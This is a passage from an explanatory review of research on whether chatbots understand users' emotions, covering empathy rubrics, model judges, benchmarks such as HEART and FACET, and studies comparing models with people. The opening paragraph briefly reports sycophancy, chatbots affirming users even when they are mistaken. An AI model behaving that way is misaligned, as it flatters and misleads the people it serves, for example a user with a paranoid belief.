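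The form itself may do harm by validating everybody. Gueorguieva and colleagues argue that a model which answers the same way in every context must be ignoring some features of the context, and they connect this with *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to affirm users even when they are mistaken. For example, "That makes sense" is a kind reply to a woman who slept well but a bad one to a man who has concluded from one unanswered text that his friends are plotting against him.

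### An average of human support

Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, has an explanation for why such replies do well. In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026), he compares them to the "wisdom of the crowd", the tendency for the average of many people's independent guesses to beat most of the individual guesses. In the classic case, Francis Galton collected hundreds of guesses at the weight of an ox at a livestock fair. Kucharski writes in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* that the average was 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198.

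Language models learn from the writing of a huge number of people, including people comforting one another. Thornton told the Association for Psychological Science that combining so many examples "wears off the sharp edges of individual human responses". On this view, a study that compares a chatbot with a doctor compares a blend of many people's efforts with one person's, so it is unsurprising when the chatbot does better.

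This explains why the models' replies resemble each other, why few of them are curt or tactless, and why they can beat the typical human writer without any special insight. However, it is an argument by analogy, and Thornton did not test it with an experiment.

The analogy also leaves open what the average is close to. Kucharski points out that somebody could check the ox's weight. A reply to the laid-off user could be close to what most readers would like to see or to what she felt, and these may differ. Averaging removes errors that point in different directions, but not an error that most people share. If nearly everybody assumes that a woman who loses her job is grieving, the average reply will be about grief. The wisdom of the crowd is therefore a reason to expect good normative accuracy from a chatbot, but no reason to expect distinctive accuracy.

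*Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications* describes an older system that clearly shows the gap between expressed sympathy and accurate understanding. The program searched a large collection of online support messages for suitable ones and presented them as its own. The human author of each message may well have understood its original recipient, but was not writing to the program's user. When a message suits the user, it is because people often have similar troubles.

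The analogy may understate what modern models can do, because they don't retrieve whole messages. A model writes a reply to the specific message, which includes the detail about sleep. Its training text presumably includes replies by people who noticed hints of that kind, so the relevant crowd may be perceptive. Developers also train models further after they have learned from human text, sometimes in ways that reward warmth, so the result need not be an average of what people wrote.

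### Feeling it and writing it down

If chatbots score well partly because they follow a good formula, people may score badly because they lack one, even when they understand the other person. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*. They asked 968 US adults to support a partner in three short text conversations. The partner was a language model playing someone with a problem, such as a lost job or a parent with cancer.

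A model then scored each participant on six behaviours. Participants gained credit for encouraging their partner to say more, validating emotions, and demonstrating understanding, which meant paraphrasing. They lost credit for giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to themselves, and dismissing emotions.

People who described themselves as empathic did no better than others, and self-rated empathy accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in scores. After the conversations, 87% of participants said they had shown "quite a bit" or "very much" that they understood their partner's pain and emotions, but the model rated only 9% as having done so effectively. Kumar and colleagues call this the "silent empathy effect", in which people feel empathy but fail to express it.

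Some participants received written feedback from an AI coach after their first and second conversations. Their overall scores rose by 0.98 standard deviations, and their scores for demonstrating understanding rose by 0.46, relative to participants without any training. Their conversations did not get longer. In about a quarter of the conversations after coaching, people reused at least one three-word phrase from the coach's examples, such as "it sounds like". A couple of paragraphs of feedback probably didn't make anyone much better at working out what another person feels. It seems more likely that people learned to write down things they had kept to themselves. If so, their initial scores were low partly because they didn't express what they understood.

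Poor expression may be only part of the reason for the low scores, as some of the low scorers may also have misread their partners. Participants' confidence that they had understood is weak evidence that they had, since self-rated empathy had almost no correlation with accuracy in Zaki and colleagues' experiments. Nobody could check whether they had understood, because the partner was a model with a background story and had given no report of its own to compare with the participants' impressions.

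The coach and the judge were also the same model, GPT-4o, working from the same framework, so the coaching taught people what the judge would reward. To test whether other people would notice the differences the judge scored, the researchers asked 150 people to pick which of two conversations would make someone feel more heard. They chose the higher-scoring conversation 73% of the time when the scores differed by 5 points and 93% when they differed by 10. When the scores differed by 1 point, they did no better than guessing. This suggests that the scores correspond to something people can see, at least when the difference is large.

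The study also provides some evidence on whether newer models still sound alike. The researchers had four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, play the supporter, and measured the distance in meaning between each message and the most similar one in another conversation about the same trouble. The distance averaged about 0.2 for the models and 0.44 for randomly chosen people. Repeated runs of one model would naturally resemble each other more than different people do. But people who scored in the top tenth also wrote more alike than the rest, at 0.35 to 0.38, which suggests that the rubric rewards a conventional way of writing.

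### Rubrics and model judges

The most widely used rubric for empathy in text is probably EPITOME, which Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2020 for messages about mental health. A scorer answers three questions about a reply, each with "no", "weak" or "strong" communication:

- *Emotional reactions*: does the reply express warmth, compassion or concern?
- *Interpretations*: does it communicate an understanding of the person's experiences and feelings?
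- *Explorations*: does it try to find out more about them?

A scorer might mark the three replies to the laid-off user like this:

| | Warm reply | Plain reply | "What was it like to wake up on Friday after sleeping through?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Strong | None | None |
| Interpretations | Strong | Strong | None |
| Explorations | None | None | Strong |

This is a clear improvement on a single score for empathy because it separates warmth from signs of understanding and gives credit for asking. But the warm and plain replies get the same mark for interpretations, although they attribute quite different feelings to her. The mark depends on whether a reply communicates an understanding, even if that understanding is wrong.

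Scoring thousands of replies by hand is expensive, so researchers increasingly use a *model judge*, a language model that scores replies against a rubric. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, tested how well this works. They compared three kinds of scorer on 200 conversations, 50 from each of four collections, using 21 questions from four rubrics, including EPITOME. The scorers were three communication experts who also co-wrote the paper, less expert people recruited online, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

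The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Large disagreements lower it more than small ones.

| Question | Experts with each other | Model with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorations | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Emotional reactions | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Interpretations | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Demonstrating understanding through paraphrase | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
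| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

(The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd's median, but 0.33 is what its figures for the individual questions produce.)

Overall, the model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. The comparison slightly favors the model, because the researchers compared its scores with the median of the three experts' scores, which is steadier than any one expert's. Even so, the model agreed with the experts much better than the crowd did. The crowd gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

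Experts agreed far more easily on whether a reply asks a question or gives advice than on whether it shows understanding. In one example from the paper, a reply contains the sentence "Being alone is difficult", which the experts counted as a weak interpretation because it paraphrases the person's situation. A crowd worker thought the same reply showed strong understanding, but cited a remark about reconnecting with an old friend, which describes the reply writer's own life. The crowd agreed with the experts most on emotional reactions, so untrained readers seem to recognise warmth more reliably than understanding.

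Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) describes the models as almost as good as experts at "identifying empathy". This description is fair if empathy means a way of communicating. Kumar and colleagues say they set aside how well one person understands another and studied how words may make somebody feel.

In one of the four collections, the people who received the replies also rated them on six of the questions. The crowd's median agreement with these recipients was 0.33, and the experts' was only 0.11. People wrote all the replies in this comparison, so it doesn't show who would best predict reactions to a chatbot.

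Weighted kappa falls when one group rates more generously than another, even if both put the replies in much the same order, so a value of 0.11 between experts and recipients does not show that experts have no idea how recipients feel. Kumar and colleagues suspect that recipients and crowd workers both inflated their ratings out of politeness, which would be a poor reason for those two groups to agree. The low value is still a problem for model judges, because the main evidence in their favor is that they agree with experts, and a judge that copied the experts faithfully would presumably also disagree with recipients. A closer match with recipients would not be enough to show that a judge recognizes accurate understanding, since recipients can feel heard by an inaccurate reply.

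### When the judges disagree

Iyer, Aggarwal and colleagues gave model judges a harder task in *HEART* (2026), a benchmark built on 300 unfinished support conversations. People and 16 models each wrote the next message, and judges compared the messages in pairs. The human judges followed their own sense of which was better. The model judges had a rubric with five dimensions:

- *Human alignment*: does it sound like something a thoughtful person might say?
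- *Empathic responsiveness*: does it acknowledge and validate feelings and convey understanding?
- *Attunement*: does it follow the specific details and emotional signals in the conversation?
- *Resonance*: does it move the conversation forward in a helpful way?
- *Task-following*: does it stay within its proper role and address the person's goals?

Human judges preferred the model's message in 46.8% of the comparisons between a model and a person, and the person's in 35.8%. The rest were ties. Model judges agreed with human judges 78.7% of the time, almost as often as human judges agreed with each other (79.5%).

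Attunement comes closest to understanding, and scoring it separately does reveal something. GPT-5 beat 91% of the field on attunement but only 69% on empathic responsiveness. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the order was reversed, at 34% and 48%. A single score would have hidden that these two models have different strengths. (Some of the benchmark's authors work for Hippocratic AI, whose own model came second overall, so its ranking deserves some caution.)

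When the human judges had no clear consensus, the model judges' agreement with them fell to 61.3%. When the model judges disagreed with people, they were more likely to favour a warm but generic message, such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way." This bias is a serious problem for measuring understanding because it appears in ambiguous cases, where a reply that addresses something specific would be most useful.

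Adding more model judges may not help. Judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed with each other 85.9% of the time on average, more often than they agreed with people. If they share a bias toward generic warmth, a panel of all three will have it too.

### Ten people with the same message

Better prompts or stronger models might correct that bias, but a judge that reads only the message and the reply still couldn't distinguish between users who write the same words and feel differently. Suppose ten people send the laid-off user's message, word for word, and all get the plain reply. Seven are relieved and ashamed, and three are exhausted and grieving. The reply is right only for the first seven, but the judge has no basis for scoring the ten identical conversations differently.

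The writer of the reply couldn't tell the ten people apart either, so it would be harsh to blame the writer for the three misses. The judge needs to know whether the split is seven to three or three to seven, since this determines which reply is the better guess, but the text doesn't show it. A judge has to rely on its own assumptions about people who write such messages. If it learned them from much the same text as the model that wrote the reply, it may approve a mistake because it would have made the same one. Human experts would add experience of other people, but they would be reading the same words.

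The judge can still catch a reply that contradicts the message, for instance by commiserating about a sleepless night, and it can tell a specific guess from a vague one. In a longer conversation, it may also see the user's reaction. If she answers, "No, I'm not grieving, that's what's so odd," the judge can mark the guess as wrong. *HEART* doesn't allow for this, because each message under test is the last one in its conversation. And many users who have been misread don't object, but write "thanks", as they would if the reply had been right.

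## Tests against what the person said they felt

Several teams have asked writers what they felt, had a language model infer those feelings from the writers' text, and scored its inferences against the writers' own accounts, much as psychologists would score a person's. The model gives ratings or labels instead of writing a reply, so kind wording can't raise its score.

### Stories on paper and on film

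Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026), in *Reading between the lines*, followed the psychologists' own experiments most closely. They used films of people telling emotional stories from their own lives. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini received only the transcripts. Some of the 127 students read the same transcripts, while the others watched the films and could also see the speakers' faces and hear their voices. The models were at least as accurate as the students, both overall and for positive and negative emotions separately.

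The research on people gave little reason to expect this result, since people who read the transcript in Hall and Schmid Mast's experiment did much worse than those who watched the video. Oded and colleagues conclude that the words alone can be enough for an accurate appraisal, and that people may not make full use of them.

But a model could match students at reading strangers and still miss most of what somebody felt, since Hall and Schmid Mast's students earned only 21% of the available points. A person telling an emotional story on camera also probably explains more than the laid-off user in the invented case, who mentioned a good night's sleep and left the reader to infer the rest.

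USC ICT's *Investigating Emotional Reasoning and Appraisal Bias in LLMs* reports a similar result from a much larger collection of 5,636 autobiographical accounts of emotional experiences by English, French and German speakers. Predictions by GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 aligned closely with what people had reported, including their appraisals (how they had judged the event that caused the emotion).

### Labels from the people who wrote the posts

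Most of what people type is shorter and less explicit than a story told for researchers. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 US social media users for posts they had written in the past year. The users submitted 729 posts and labelled each one either "neutral" or with every emotion it expressed from a list of 27.

Six other people then labelled each post from the same list. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the author on at least two of these. Five models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) also labelled the posts. Both people and models saw screenshots, and more than half of the posts included a picture, so the task involved interpreting images as well as text. The researchers pooled each group's labels by majority vote and compared the result with the author's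 own labels. They repeated the comparison after merging the labels into seven broad groups, such as joy, anger and fear.

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 | Precision, broad groups | Recall, broad groups | F1, broad groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
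| People unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the layoff case, the plain reply had a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, which gives an F1 of 0.8. The warm reply, with 1/2 and 1/3, gets 0.4. So does a reply that lists twelve emotions, including all three of hers, since its recall is perfect but its precision is only 0.25. F1 therefore gives the same score to a reply that says too little and one that says far too much, which is a good reason to look at the other two figures as well. (Li and colleagues worked out each figure separately for every emotion and then averaged, so the F1 scores in the table don't follow exactly from the numbers beside them.)

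The models' lead came almost entirely from higher recall, which they achieved by naming more emotions. They identified half of the emotions that authors chose, while people similar to the author identified fewer than a third. The models' precision was the same as that of these people. For every ten emotions that authors chose, the models would choose about 13 and get five right, while people similar to the author would choose about eight and get three right.

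The models seem to have had a real advantage beyond choosing more labels. Extra labels chosen at random would have lowered their precision, but it held up. People presumably choose the emotions they are surest of first, so if the human annotators had gone on to choose 13, their later guesses would probably have been worse than their earlier ones.

However, the voting may have exaggerated how much people missed. An emotion counted for a group of three people only if at least two of them chose it. If one chose joy, another excitement and the third admiration, none of these counted, even if the author had chosen all three. The models agreed with one another more often, so voting removed fewer of their choices. Before the votes were combined, the individual annotators who resembled the author had an average recall of 0.39 per post. This figure was calculated differently from the 0.29 in the table,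 but it suggests that the average person missed less than the group's vote did.

About six in ten of the labels the models chose were ones the author hadn't chosen. Merging the labels into broad groups raised the models' precision only to 0.57, so they weren't just confusing similar emotions such as joy and excitement. Relief was among the hardest emotions for both people and models to recognise, so a chatbot and a person are both fairly likely to miss the laid-off user's main feeling.

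The models also almost never labeled a post as expressing no emotion. Their vote was "neutral" for 0.1% of posts, compared with 6.3% for the people who wrote them and a little over 4% for the other people. A chatbot with the same habit would tend to see emotion in messages from people who only wanted information.

### Expressed or felt

The people who wrote the posts labelled the emotions each post expressed, which may differ from what they felt. Someone who posts a cheerful holiday photograph on a lonely evening could correctly label it with joy and leave out the loneliness. Li and colleagues treat the labels as a record of the writer's inner state, and the two must often coincide. But a reader who sees only the post has an easier task if the writer reports only what the post was meant to show.

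Some writers evidently reported more feeling than their posts showed. One used a smiley face when introducing a pet dove called Toki, and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Others chose "neutral" for posts that contained obvious emotional cues. The researchers judged that 9.2% of the writers' labels didn't fit the posts, but kept them in the analysis. This was sensible, because such a label may be a careless answer, but it may also come from someone who felt something and didn't show it.

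The models could have scored lower against a different answer key. Computer scientists often build emotion tests from the labels of crowd workers or experts. If Li and colleagues had used the majority view of the people similar to the author as their answer key, the models would have been marked wrong for choosing an emotion that the author also chose but those people missed. Agreement with other people is a poor substitute for asking the author when those people identify fewer than a third of the author's emotions.

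### Emotion ratings and feeling heard in one experiment

None of these tests measured how people felt about a reply. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) measured both emotion detection and feeling heard in the same experiment. Participants recorded a description of a complex situation they were dealing with, and rated their happiness, sadness, fear, anger, surprise and disgust from 1 to 7. Some then received a reply from another online participant, and others from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time. The human writers had no special training, according to USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard*, and the researchers matched the length of the chatbot's replies to theirs.

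The researchers varied the stated source of the replies independently of the real one. They also asked both Bing Chat and the human responders to estimate the participant's six ratings. *실험 & 통계 분석 실습* ("Experiment and Statistical Analysis Practice"), a Korean course page that reruns the study's data, reports that Bing Chat's replies averaged 5.74 for feeling heard on a scale from 1 to 7, while the human replies averaged 5.17. The score combined six statements, including one that the reply made the participant feel understood.

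Replies labelled as human averaged 5.81 and replies labelled as AI 5.13, so the AI label lowered scores by about as much as the chatbot's wording had raised them. When the labels were truthful, scores for chatbot and human replies did not differ significantly.

The estimates of emotions are a separate result. For 221 participants, the data include estimates from both a person and Bing Chat, so the two can be compared on the same people. Each figure below is the average distance from the participant's own rating, in points on the seven-point scale:

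| Emotion | Bing Chat's error | Human responders' error |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Sadness | 1.25 | 1.58 |
| Fear | 1.58 | 1.85 |
| Disgust | 1.16 | 1.43 |
| Surprise | 1.28 | 1.47 |
| Anger | 1.61 | 1.61 |

Bing Chat was significantly closer on four of the six emotions, with no clear difference on surprise or anger. Its average error across all six was 1.29 points, only 0.2 points lower than the human responders' 1.49.

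Bing Chat did better on both measures, but this doesn't mean that people felt more heard *because* its estimates of their feelings were more accurate. Recipients saw only the replies, not the estimates, and a writer can estimate someone's sadness correctly without mentioning it. The replies also differed in emotional support, which other raters in a follow-up scored at 5.76 for the chatbot's replies and 4.64 for the human ones. Replies with more emotional support tended to make people feel more heard, but that link was also weak, accounting for only about 3% of the variation.

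A better test is to compare replies from the same source with the same label and see whether people felt more heard when the estimates were closer. The course page prints ten complete cases in which people received Bing Chat's reply and knew it came from Bing Chat. The correlation between the size of the error and feeling heard is −0.37 in these cases. This is the direction one would expect if accuracy helps, but with so few cases the true figure could be anything from a strong link to none. The estimates for three people were off by 1.33 points on average, and two of those people still gave the reply 7 out of 7. The full data, with hundreds of cases, could give a much firmer answer.

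The AI label took 0.32 points off participants' ratings of how accurately the reply captured what they had said, but 0.70 points off their ratings of whether the responder had understood them. In the Rubin studies, the label generally affected ratings of understanding less than ratings of caring, but these results suggest that the wording of the question matters. People seem more willing to accept that a chatbot's reply is accurate than that the chatbot understood them.

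### Knowing the situation or knowing the person

In these studies, models inferred people's emotions about as well as other people did, and often better, on tests that gave no credit for sympathy. The people they outperformed were strangers, mostly without training, and the margins were sometimes small. Still, the results are evidence that a chatbot's sympathetic reply can reflect some grasp of the user's feelings.

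The studies provide less evidence on whether the models' accuracy is normative or distinctive, because neither Li and colleagues' scores nor the average errors in the Yin study separate the two.

In the ten printed cases from the Yin study, giving everyone the same estimates would have been almost as accurate as the estimates Bing Chat gave. Three of the ten people did receive the same estimates: happiness 1, sadness 6, fear 5, anger 4, surprise 2 and disgust 3. One was a mother considering sending her son to live with his father, another was worn out by a cousin's problems, and the third was a man looking after his father while dealing with troubles of his own. If Bing Chat had given this profile to all ten people, its average error would have been 1.15 points, compared with its actual error of 1.03.

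These cases also allow a rough version of the regression that separates the two kinds of accuracy, using the ten people's average rating of each emotion as the norm. Bing Chat's estimates closely followed the usual pattern of a lot of sadness and very little happiness (N = 1.1). When a person's rating was one point above the average, Bing Chat's estimate rose by about a third of a point (D = 0.35), so it responded to differences between people, but much less than it should have.

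Even the 0.35 may overstate how well a model understands individuals. The ten people were in ten different situations, so a model could get part of the way there just by knowing that some troubles are worse than others. Bing Chat gave low estimates for someone deciding whether to repair a truck or buy a new one, which anyone might have done without insight into that person. To find out whether a model understands individuals, researchers would need several people who had been through much the same thing but felt differently about it.

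One of the ten people had been laid off and rated their surprise at 4. Bing Chat rated it at 7, the maximum, and wrote in its reply that the layoff "must have been a huge shock". The standard profile would have been closer than Bing Chat's estimate, which was tailored to a typical layoff. This is one case, and the person may well have been somewhat shocked, but the warm reply in the invented case makes the same sort of mistake.

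In the Li study, the models' agreement with the posts' writers was above chance for most emotions, so the models did distinguish between posts. But the posts were about different things, so the same doubt applies. Telling the models the writer's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference. This information could only have improved the models' estimates of what people in a certain group feel, so the result doesn't show whether the models used anything specific to the individual.

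### Guessing the exact word

Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Unfeeling*, got less favorable results from a harder test. They collected more than 33,000 Reddit posts in which people named their own feelings in phrases such as "I feel [emotion]", using 251 different emotion words. They blanked out the emotion and asked 14 models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o, to fill it in. The models had low accuracy at finding the exact word, though they could learn from worked examples.

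An advantage of the method is that the writer chose the target word freely while telling the story, rather than from a researcher's list. But a model that chose a near synonym was still marked wrong. One person wrote that they felt afraid after getting a role in a film, and the rest of the post included the words "now am scared". A model that filled the blank with "scared" would have named the feeling correctly but received no credit.

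The same post shows that the blanks could also be too easy to fill, because people who name a feeling once often name it again. Everyone in the collection had stated their feelings at least once, so the test provides little evidence about how well models understand people who only hint.

To deal with the synonyms, Shu and colleagues also broke each word down into eight basic emotions, such as fear and sadness, and compared the mixtures. Some models identified the right basic emotions even when they missed the exact word. Reading through the answers, the researchers found that the models' choices fitted textbook definitions of emotions but sometimes reflected the context less than the writers' own words did. This is consistent with a model that is better at normative than distinctive accuracy, but it is an impression from reading examples, not a measurement of either.

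A small study of a different kind of inference raises a similar doubt. In *Reading Users' Minds from What They Say* (2024), Zhu, Chong and colleagues asked 24 people to comment on a product and report the goals and psychological needs behind their comments. GPT-4 inferred these as accurately as 20 people with a background in design, and sometimes more accurately. GPT-3.5 did well on goals but had trouble with needs.

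The score for needs measured how closely the model's 13 ratings matched the user's in overall pattern. A model could therefore have scored quite well by guessing the same typical pattern for every vacuum cleaner.

Zhu and colleagues also prompted the models to adopt the user's perspective and imagine the full experience before answering. Overall, this didn't improve the models' accuracy. Similar advice hadn't improved people's accuracy either in the experiments by Eyal, Steffel and Epley.

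### Pooled answers and older models

The Li study compared groups, but a user normally talks to one model. Pooling tends to cancel out individual mistakes, so a single model might do worse than the five together. The difference may be small, because all five models agreed on whether an emotion was present in 84% of cases on average. However, that figure includes many easy cases where the emotion was plainly absent. The Yin study is closer to ordinary use because it compared one chatbot's estimates with one person's, and the chatbot's lead was modest.

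All of these results also come from old models. Bing Chat dates from 2023, the models in the Li study are from 2023 and 2024, and the most recent version named in any of the studies is Gemini 2.0. Models have since improved so much at other tasks that these scores are more likely to understate than overstate what a current model can infer. A stronger model might improve on distinctive accuracy in particular, by making better use of small details such as the laid-off user's good night's sleep.

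However, a newer model can learn only so much from the same text. The man looking after his father rated his disgust at 7, and Bing Chat guessed 3. A newer model might notice a hint of disgust in his account if there was one, but otherwise it would have to ask him.

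## Emotion tests scored with an answer key

Test writers can invent a person, describe their situation and decide in advance what they feel, which is much quicker than finding real people and asking what they felt. Psychologists built tests of emotional intelligence this way long before chatbots existed, and AI researchers now give these tests to models or write their own.

In one item from the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU), an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace. Test-takers choose what Alfonso is most likely to feel: joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The right answer is presumably relief. The answer key comes from appraisal theory, which explains emotions by how people judge events and links relief to the end of something unpleasant.

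Relief is a sensible answer, but Alfonso is fictional and can't confirm it. A real employee might be sad to lose a harsh boss who had taught him a lot. Because the question is about what Alfonso is "most likely" to feel, it tests normative accuracy. Other tests base their answer key on expert judgment or the most common response, but someone other than the target still decides the correct answer.

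### Six models and five tests

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, while the people in the tests' original validation studies averaged 56%.

| Test | What test-takers choose | Source of the key | Models | People |
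|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | What someone feels | Appraisal theory | 78% | 60% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test | Which two emotions someone feels | Theory and research on emotional cues | 85% | 67% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | The most effective thing for someone to do | Experts | 78% | 52% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, Regulation | What they would think in an upsetting situation at work | Research on helpful and harmful ways of thinking | 86% | 56% |
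| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, Management | What they would do about someone else's emotion at work | Conflict management theory | 75% | 45% |

Only the first two tests are about what somebody feels. The models led by 18 points on both, and by 26 to 30 points on the other three.

The Regulation result is less impressive than it looks. Test-takers pick two of four thoughts and get half marks for each of the two helpful ones they choose. Picking at random would average 50%, so people's 56% is barely better than chance. But test-takers are told to choose what they *would* think, and many people may admit that they would blame themselves or their boss. A model can choose the healthiest-sounding thoughts, so some of its lead may reflect people's honesty.

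The size of the lead also depends on which people the models are compared with. *Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) compared models' STEU scores with those of psychology students in Sydney, who had averaged 71%. GPT-4o scored 80%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 73% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 71%. On another test, about lies and misunderstandings, all three models got perfect scores and outscored every human group, all of which were made up of children aged 5 to 12.

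Even so, the models are clearly good at matching emotions to situations. They also tended to do better on items that people found easier, with a correlation of 0.46 across 105 items.

### Whether the models had seen the items

A model may do well on a published test because the items, or discussions of them, were in its training data. Anyone can download the full item lists for the first three tests in the table. Copyright protects the Regulation items, yet the models scored highest on them. The models' lead over people was also no larger on the three tests with public items. Both results are some evidence against memorisation as the main explanation, though copyrighted text can end up in training data too.

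Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, including the answers. Raters found that 88% of the new scenarios weren't closely similar to any original. A total of 467 people took an original test and its new version, averaging 62% on the originals and 63% on the new ones. It would be hard to write tests like these from memory of the old items alone.

The averages match, but scores on individual tests differ widely. People scored 93% on the new Emotion Management test, compared with 69% on the original, but only 47% on the new Emotion Knowledge test, compared with 68% on the original. On several Emotion Knowledge items, few people chose the answer that ChatGPT-4 had marked as correct. Those items may be difficult, or ChatGPT-4 may have been wrong about what the character would feel. A better test of memorisation would use new items with a checked answer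 key and models that hadn't written them.

### Theory or the majority

The choice of answer key can change a score a lot. For *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024) generated stories in which the same event happens to a person with different wishes or expectations. In one, a private college accepts Amy and the local state college rejects her. She is disappointed if she wanted to go to the state college, but happy if she preferred the private one. The researchers labelled each version with the emotion that psychological theory predicts, then asked 567 people for their own answers.

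In one set of stories, about whether an outcome was safe and expected, individuals agreed with the majority of other people 69% of the time, but the theory's labels matched people's answers only 41% of the time. A model scored by those labels would often have lost marks for giving the majority's answer, so Gandhi and colleagues used the majority's answers as the key.

With that key, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right emotion 62% of the time in stories like Amy's, about as often as people did (64%). Guessing would have given 25%. This test comes closer than the STEU to measuring distinctive accuracy, because a model can't do well by assuming everyone reacts to a rejection the same way. But the story states what Amy wants, while a model would have to infer how the laid-off user in the invented case felt about her job.

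A majority key also lets a model outscore people without any special insight. Suppose 100 people read the laid-off user's message, and 60 choose grief and 40 choose relief. Grief becomes the right answer, and the average person scores 60%. A model that always picks the most popular answer scores 100%, even if the user was relieved.

Models may be good at picking the answer most people give. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate words and pictures for qualities such as happiness and fear. On many scales, its ratings correlated with the average human rating at about 0.9. Its ratings also varied less between repeated runs than human ratings varied between people. Predicting the typical reaction would help on a test where the most common answer is scored as correct, but not necessarily with a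 person whose reaction is unusual.

### Recognising emotions and replying to them

The tests described so far require a model to choose an answer. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, also had models write replies. Their test, FACET, has 480 items in both Chinese and English. Experts set the correct answers for 300 items, in which models identify openly expressed and hidden emotions, predict how someone will feel, choose a tactful response or judge how serious a suicide risk is. In the other 180, models reply to an invented user, usually just once.

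Lv and colleagues scored the replies by comparing them in pairs and turning the results into *Elo ratings*, a system devised for chess. A model gains points for winning a comparison and loses them for losing one. In the standard version:

expected share of wins for A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives about 91%. The formula is only a rough guide to FACET's ratings, which come from a related method, TrueSkill. TrueSkill also tracks how uncertain each rating is, and Lv and colleagues adapted it so that bigger wins count for more.

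| Model | Items with a right answer (English) | Hidden emotions (English) | Hidden emotions (Chinese) | Reply rating (English) | Reply rating (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.4% | 38.3% | 57.2% | 1041 | 1088 |
| GPT-5 | 53.8% | 31.9% | 57.6% | 949 | 825 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.4% | 33.3% | 48.2% | 1079 | 994 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 49.7% | 30.8% | 49.5% | 1080 | 1252 |
| Grok 4 | 47.1% | 30.6% | 49.8% | 1089 | 975 |
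| Kimi K2 | 46.9% | 23.3% | 38.3% | 1263 | 1214 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 44.0% | 25.8% | 51.1% | 1164 | 1054 |
| GLM-4.5 | 43.7% | 24.7% | 35.6% | 1150 | 997 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.8% | 24.2% | 39.2% | 891 | 996 |

In English, GPT-5 ranked second on the items with a right answer but eighth for its replies. Kimi K2 ranked sixth on those items and last on hidden emotions, but first for its replies. GPT-5 won only 1.4% of the English comparisons between the two, excluding draws. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two English scores was −0.08. Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but a high rating for replies did not guarantee accurate recognition.

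Every model scored lower on hidden emotions than on open ones. In one item, Mary catches her husband deleting his chats with an ex-girlfriend. When he makes excuses, she remarks how happily he and his ex are chatting and offers to keep out of the way. The answer key gives her emotion as dissatisfaction or anger.

The low English scores probably exaggerate how much the models missed. The models had to choose from 62 emotions, including anger, annoyance, irritability, resentment and dissatisfaction, and the researchers gave no credit for a close answer. The list was also designed partly to suit Chinese. One common mistake was to answer "grievance", which isn't an everyday name for a feeling in English. All nine models did worse in English at recognising open and hidden emotions, but not consistently worse at choosing a tactful response, which doesn't involve the list. Lv and colleagues compared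 the models only with each other, so it's unclear how well people would have done.

### Who judged the replies

Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the replies, although it was also one of the nine models. It compared every pair in both orders, with no labels showing which model had written each reply. There is no obvious sign that it favoured its own replies, since they ranked seventh in English and third in Chinese.

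The choice of judge may have affected the ranking in another way. Lv and colleagues compared several candidate judges with three psychological experts. Overall, GPT-5 agreed with the experts slightly more than Gemini (a kappa of 0.67 against 0.64), but Gemini agreed with them more about which replies sounded natural. The researchers prioritised naturalness because they wanted a judge that would penalise formulaic replies. The instructions also penalised length, so an English reply of more than 300 words had to be clearly better to tie.

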